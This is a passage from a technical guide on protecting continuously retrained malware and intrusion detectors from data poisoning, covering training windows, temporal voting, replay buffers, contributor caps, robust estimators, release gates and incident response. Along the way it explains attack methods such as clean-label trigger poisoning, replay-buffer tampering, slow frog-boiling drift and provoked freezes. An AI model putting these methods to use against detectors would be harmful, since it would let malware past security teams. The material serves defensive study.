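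Window length does matter for short bursts. If an attacker supplies 30% of the data for one week, the poison makes up 0.6% of a one-year window and stays there for a year. In a four-week window it makes up 7.5% but is gone in a month. A long window therefore suits an operator who mainly fears large bursts of bad data, while a short one suits an operator who wants mistakes to disappear quickly.

A detector can also base its verdict on a vote among models trained on different periods. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, train one new model per period on the last n periods of data and take the majority vote of the newest k models. An attack that began within the last τ periods can affect at most τ of the models. An attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1, because each period's data goes into n models. If the unaffected models have enough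 votes, the attacker cannot change the verdict, however much poisoned data they sent.

With monthly retraining, n = 3 and k = 11, a unanimous verdict is safe from any attack that began within the last five months or lasted at most three months. However, the majority flags a new malware family only after six of the eleven models have learned it, which takes six months if the older models miss it. Neither guarantee covers a frog-boiling attack that has run for a year. The proof also assumes that attackers cannot choose the dates on their data, so the operator should use the date a file first arrived and ignore any date stored inside it.

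Some intrusion detectors store a sample of old data, called a replay buffer, instead of using a fixed window. They mix this sample into every update so that the model does not forget earlier attacks. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured how much this helps on a public dataset of network traffic. The detector learned seven kinds of attack in four stages, with harmless traffic in each stage. Without a buffer, it ended with 77% accuracy and an average per-class F1 of 0.35. With a buffer holding 1% of each class, it reached 99.8% and 0.96.

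They then gave an attacker write access to the buffer. When the attacker changed every stored label, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.5%, which any operator would notice. In a subtler attack, the attacker changed the timing features of some stored samples and labelled them benign. With a 1% buffer, overall accuracy was still 99.9%, but attack traffic with the same timing pattern got through almost every time. Across buffers of 1% to 10%, the success rate was between 95% and 100% in six of nine measurements. The other three exceeded 100% because the estimation method gives invalid results when the attacker targets the same class twice or alters very few samples.

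An outsider who can only upload data cannot write to the buffer directly, but their poison can still enter it by passing the ordinary checks. A window drops the poison on a known date, whereas a buffer that holds a random sample of the whole history may always keep some of it. If an attacker supplies 5% of the data for three months, poison makes up 1.25% of the buffer after one year and 0.4% after three. The operator should therefore record the source and arrival date of every stored sample, so that a suspect's data can be deleted later, and have analysts regularly recheck some of the stored labels.

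### Capping contributors and holding data back

If a cap limits each contributor to a share c of the training data, an attacker needs at least ν/c accounts to reach a poisoned share of ν. The hardest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's web tests required a share of 15.2%, which would take 152 accounts under a cap of 0.1%. The cap should apply after samples are selected for labelling, since selection can multiply an attacker's share.

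Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker can pose as many users, so a cap offers less protection when accounts are cheaper to create. The cap also discards honest data. If a large publisher sends 8% of all files and the cap is 1%, the model trains on one in eight of them and may raise more false alarms on the publisher's software.

A *holding period* is a delay before the deployed model trains on any new data. It gives antivirus engines time to correct their labels and platforms time to close fraudulent accounts. The operator can also get an early warning by training a second model on the new data without deploying it, and running the cumulative test on that model.

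Holding data back before training works best against fairly fast attacks. The earlier CUSUM test tuned to a speed of 0.005 per batch catches an attack at 0.04 per batch after about 27 batches. With a holding period of 14 batches, the deployed model has trained on only 13 of those 27, so its displacement is about 0.52 instead of 1.08. An attack at 0.005 per batch takes about 243 batches to detect, and the same holding period reduces the displacement only from 1.21 to 1.15.

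The drawback is that the detector learns about new malware two weeks later, if batches are daily. An operator can reduce this delay by training immediately on malware that analysts have confirmed and holding back only the benign files, which clean-label attackers usually poison. But the model then trains on new malware alongside older benign files, and it may learn to treat anything new as malicious.

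### Which samples analysts should label

Many operators send the most unusual samples to analysts and then train on them. Yang and colleagues tested whether clean-label poisoning works against this arrangement. To succeed, the malware had to pass as benign and stay off the list of most drifted samples that analysts would inspect. That list usually held 500 samples and covered 8% of a month's Windows files in the Bodmas dataset and 12% of a month's Android apps from AndroZoo.

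The list includes two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE trains an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together, then measures how unusual a file's distance from each class centre is. Transcendent draws a boundary between the classes, then checks whether a file fits its predicted class, and differs from the other class, as much as the training files do.

The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and used them to build imitation models. They used these models to compute a single alteration, or *trigger*, that they could add to any file, and put it into correctly labelled benign programs for the victim to train on. The table shows how much of the malware carrying the trigger fooled the classifier on its own, when the attacker's imitation was the same type of classifier.

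| Data and size of the alteration | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, a quarter of the full range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas, full range | 100% | 100% |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 100.0% |

With the large alterations, the trigger already fooled a clean classifier, so poisoning could add almost nothing. The gain of nearly 16 points on AndroZoo with 50 features is a better measure of the poison's effect.

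Attacks that succeeded against the classifier did not always succeed against the drift detectors. More poison could make the combined attack less successful, both against CADE and against Transcendent when it used the same kind of autoencoder. Yang and colleagues attribute this to crowding near the benign centre. The autoencoder has to represent the poisoned files differently from one another to reconstruct them, and there is little room to do so near the centre, so it moves files with the trigger further out, where they look drifted.

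Their measurements support this for small autoencoders. On Bodmas, when the attacker's imitation was also a small autoencoder, the average distance of these files from the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

Autoencoders also did better against the attacks without poisoning. On Bodmas, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's internal features, because the classifier's training doesn't force the two classes far apart. Large changes made to fool the classifier could also make a file look unlike anything in the training data, and CADE then put it on the analysts' list.

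The experiments covered one retraining in which every added sample was poison, so they do not show whether the protection holds against slow attacks. If the protection comes from crowding, it should be weakest against an attacker who adds a few files at a time.

OWAD, the method that Han and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, chooses samples differently. It is for detectors that learn only from normal data. OWAD first converts each score into a rank among known normal samples. It then tests whether the new ranks differ from the old by more than chance, by repeatedly shuffling old and new samples together. If they do, OWAD gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1 and minimises

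L_acc + λ₁ L_lab + λ₂ L_det.

The first term measures how badly the weighted samples reproduce the new distribution. The second penalises dropping old samples and adding new ones, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Analysts then label only the new samples with high weights. During retraining, another penalty discourages changes to the parameters most important for old data that is still valid.

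On logs from a supercomputer, with labels for at most 30% of the new data, OWAD cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Needing fewer labels gives analysts more time for each sample. But OWAD selects the samples that best represent the new distribution, including any that an attacker has added, and an analyst would approve poisoned samples that really are normal. The selected samples also join the reference for the next round, which makes it a rolling reference. Han and colleagues left OWAD's resistance to attack for future work.

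Part of the labelling budget should go to random samples, whichever method picks the unusual ones. An attacker cannot influence a random draw by making files look strange or ordinary, and the labels give an unbiased estimate of the detector's error rate. If 100 of 500 labels go to random samples, analysts see a fifth fewer unusual files.

### Estimators that a minority cannot move far

A *robust estimator* limits how far a minority of the data can move it, whatever that minority contains. The median is the simplest case. If honest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker with a share ν can move the median by at most

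Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ν))),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the bell curve lies. This gives 0.07 for a share of 5% and 0.32 for 20%. For comparison, an operator who uses the mean and rejects anything more than 3 from the current centre limits a patient attacker to 0.16 and 0.75. If the operator recomputes the median from new data each round and the honest data stays the same, patience gains the attacker nothing.

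An honest minority can't move the median far either. If 20% of customers adopt a new way of paying, the median moves by at most the same 0.32, and a fraud filter may keep treating those customers as abnormal. When there is no attack, the median also has a standard error about 25% larger than the mean's.

In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues used a robust estimator to protect the PCA traffic monitor that their own chaff attacks had defeated. Ordinary PCA maximises variance, which a few extreme readings can change a great deal. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the greatest median absolute deviation:

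S = 1.4826 × medianᵢ |rᵢ − median(r)|,

where rᵢ is the position of reading i along the direction under test. The constant makes S equal to the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. An attacker would have to control half the readings to change S without limit. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the search step by step: the algorithm tries a grid of angles around its best direction so far, then narrows the grid. ANTIDOTE also computes its alarm line from medians, since the usual formula assumed bell-shaped errors and the real errors had heavier tails.

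On clean traffic, the two detectors performed about equally well. When chaff added 10% to the traffic, ordinary PCA's trade-off between catching floods and raising false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. That comparison used a single poisoned week from August 2004, so it covers a one-shot attack but not the slower Boiling Frog attack.

### Comparing a new model with an old one before release

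A release gate tests each new model on a guarded test set and blocks it if it scores worse than an older model by more than a set tolerance. The choice of older model matters as much as the tolerance. If the gate allows a loss of half a percentage point against last month's model, an attacker can lower the score by six points in a year. If the gate always compares against the same trusted model, the total loss can't exceed half a point. However, the trusted model becomes outdated, and even without an attack, newer models may get worse at spotting malware that no longer circulates. An operator can run both comparisons, with a wider tolerance for the one against the trusted model, and replace the trusted model only after a full audit.

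Because both models score the same files, the gate should count the files on which they disagree. If b is the number of files that only the old model gets right and c the number that only the new one does, the test is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the old model catches 1,800 of 2,000 guarded malware files and the new one 1,770, with b = 60 and c = 30. Then z = 3.2, which is strong evidence of a real loss. Comparing the two catch rates as if they came from separate samples gives only z = 1.5.

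Small families are harder to protect. With 50 families, the gate needs a strict threshold for each, such as a p-value of 0.001, to avoid blocking too many legitimate releases. If the new model gains no files in a family, the gate blocks it only when it loses at least eleven, which is more than a quarter of a family of 40.

The gate should also apply Kloft and Laskov's stop rule, which halts updates when the false-positive rate passes a cap. Analysts can estimate that rate during normal operation by checking a random sample of the detector's alarms. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 inputs in a week, and analysts find that 40 of 200 sampled alarms are false. That implies about 200 false alarms in total, or 0.2% of harmless inputs, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points.

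The cap should be somewhat above the highest rate from periods the operator considers clean. If ordinary drift keeps triggering the cap, the detector can't learn. Raising the cap from 0.5% to 1% only slightly increases the limit on displacement for an attacker with a 5% share.

A model can also pass the gate and fail after the next update, as in the build-up attack by Pang and colleagues. For a detector that learns continuously, the operator can train a copy of the candidate on a few more ordinary batches and test it again. This takes some extra computing time but no extra labels.

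### The response procedure

When the evidence points to an attack, the operator can proceed in this order.

1. Freeze the updates. Continue to collect data, and let the cumulative test run on without resetting it, because a reset gives the attacker a new allowance.
2. Go back to the last trusted model. The last time the CUSUM total was zero is an estimate of when the movement began, but a slow attack may have started earlier. Test several stored models from before that date on the guarded data, and deploy the newest one that still does as well as the older ones.
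3. Trace and remove the suspect data. Start with the contributors who account for most of the movement. Search the replay buffer as well as the training window, and replace any labels that came from models trained since the attack may have begun.
4. Retrain from scratch on what remains. A model that starts from the suspect parameters may inherit the attacker's progress.
5. Compare the trusted, suspect and retrained models, both on the guarded data and on recent samples whose labels experts have checked.

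If the retrained model detects the targeted malware again and performs as well on recent samples as the suspect model did, the operator can release it. If it regains none of the lost detections and performs worse on recent samples, the removed data was probably legitimate and the operator should return it to the training set.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that can help with the tracing when the suspected attack is a backdoor. The test assumes that the model is already poisoned and that the attacker's malware passes because it carries a fixed trigger. The operator adds random noise to a suspicious input many times and measures how much the model's malware score changes. The score should change more when noise breaks a trigger than when noise is added to an input that is new but has no trigger.

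They trained detectors on network traffic, leaving out one application at a time to represent natural drift. When they left out Gmail, the score changed by about 225% for inputs with the trigger, 150% for Gmail, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best thresholds across all the poisoned models were between 140% and 160%. Gmail's average is within that range, so a filter set there would probably discard many Gmail sessions too. CADE also could not reliably separate poisoned samples from drifted ones when tested on Android apps.

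Once analysts have found a trigger this way, they can search the training data for it. The test is little use against an attacker who gradually moves the detector's decision boundary without a trigger, because it relies on noise breaking the trigger.

### When freezing does harm

Han and colleagues recorded the harm from not updating a detector during natural drift. The detector watched the logs of control-system devices at a Chinese electricity company for 18 weeks. The table shows the number of false alarms in three of those weeks.

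| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and the use of file transfers had changed. On device C, a system update around week 9 changed the order in which services started, and the detector soon treated normal operation as abnormal. A freeze can therefore be harmless for two months and then become harmful within days, and an analyst is likely to miss a real alarm among 3,000 false ones.

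Whether a freeze is worth it depends on the probability p that the drift is an attack. Let A be the weekly harm that freezing prevents if there is an attack, and F the weekly harm of an outdated model if there isn't. Freezing pays when

p A > (1 − p) F.

In the last section, p was 15% after a single positive check, with 1% of drift alarms due to attacks. At that p, A has to be almost six times F. A fraud filter losing money to one criminal group may meet that condition, but a vibration monitor on an isolated turbine probably doesn't.

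An attacker can also provoke a freeze by sending a burst of conspicuous data, wait for the operator to stop updating, and then release malware that the frozen model has never seen. If each freeze lasts two weeks and the attacker provokes one a month, the detector is frozen about half the time. The burst is much easier to prepare than poison that must stay hidden, because it only has to be noticed.

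The best protection is to freeze as little of the retraining as possible. The operator can set aside data from the suspect sources and keep retraining on the rest, including malware that the company's own analysts have confirmed. If a full freeze is necessary, it should have an end date, after which the operator releases a model trained without the suspect data. During the freeze, the operator can use simple rules to block the most important new malware.

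Attackers can also exploit the practice of setting data aside. An attacker who imitates an honest publisher's files may get that publisher's data excluded along with the attacker's own. Before excluding an established contributor, the operator should check whether the data came from the contributor's usual account.

### Rehearsing an attack on dated data

An operator can estimate what the rules will achieve by replaying old data in the order it arrived. Wang and Feizi built a benchmark this way from 191,939 news headlines published over 71 months. For each month from the 37th on, they trained a model on all the earlier months and tested it on that month. News topics changed a good deal over that time, so the data included natural drift. An operator can test a detector the same way, using their own files and the labels that were available on each date. Using today's corrected labels would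 make the detector look better than it was.

The first run, with no added attack, shows how many false alarms and blocked releases the rules cause, and how much they reduce accuracy compared with plain monthly retraining. The operator then chooses a target, such as one malware family, and simulates attacks with different combinations of poisoned share and speed. The share might be 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and the speed ranges from all the poison in one round to a build-up over thirty. Each combination needs several starting dates, because natural drift may help the attacker in some months and hinder them in others.

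Every attacked run should have a matching clean run with the same data and random settings. The operator can then separate the attacker's effect from natural drift, which they cannot do in live operation.

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Displacement at alarm | The difference between the attacked and clean runs in the target's average score, in the round of the alarm |
| Detection delay | Rounds from the first poisoned batch to the first alarm that the clean run does not also raise |
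| False alarms | Alarms in the clean runs |
| Lost accuracy | The difference between clean runs with and without the rules, measured on the following month's data |

Runs that never raise an alarm should be counted separately and reported with their final displacement. Leaving them out would make the average delay look short in the conditions where the test fails most often.

Five shares, five speeds and ten starting dates make 250 attacked runs, or up to 8,750 trainings if each run covers 35 months. If the starting dates are spread evenly, the operator can skip about half of these trainings by reusing the clean models up to the start of each attack.

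False alarms are harder to measure than delays because few occur in a few years of data. If a daily test raises none in three years, or 1,095 batches, the operator can be 95% confident only that false alarms are more than about 365 batches apart on average. Recombining the record in blocks of several weeks gives more clean runs and preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring days. The old data may also contain an undetected attack, which would make the alarm lines too lax.

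The operator should repeat the rehearsal with one rule switched off at a time, to see how much displacement each rule prevents and how much it lowers accuracy. The worst result on the grid matters more than the average, because a real attacker will look for the speed and share that the rules handle least well. A few runs should include an attacker who adjusts each batch to the current model, and one who only wants to provoke a freeze. In those runs, the operator should measure how much new malware gets through before the detector resumes updating.
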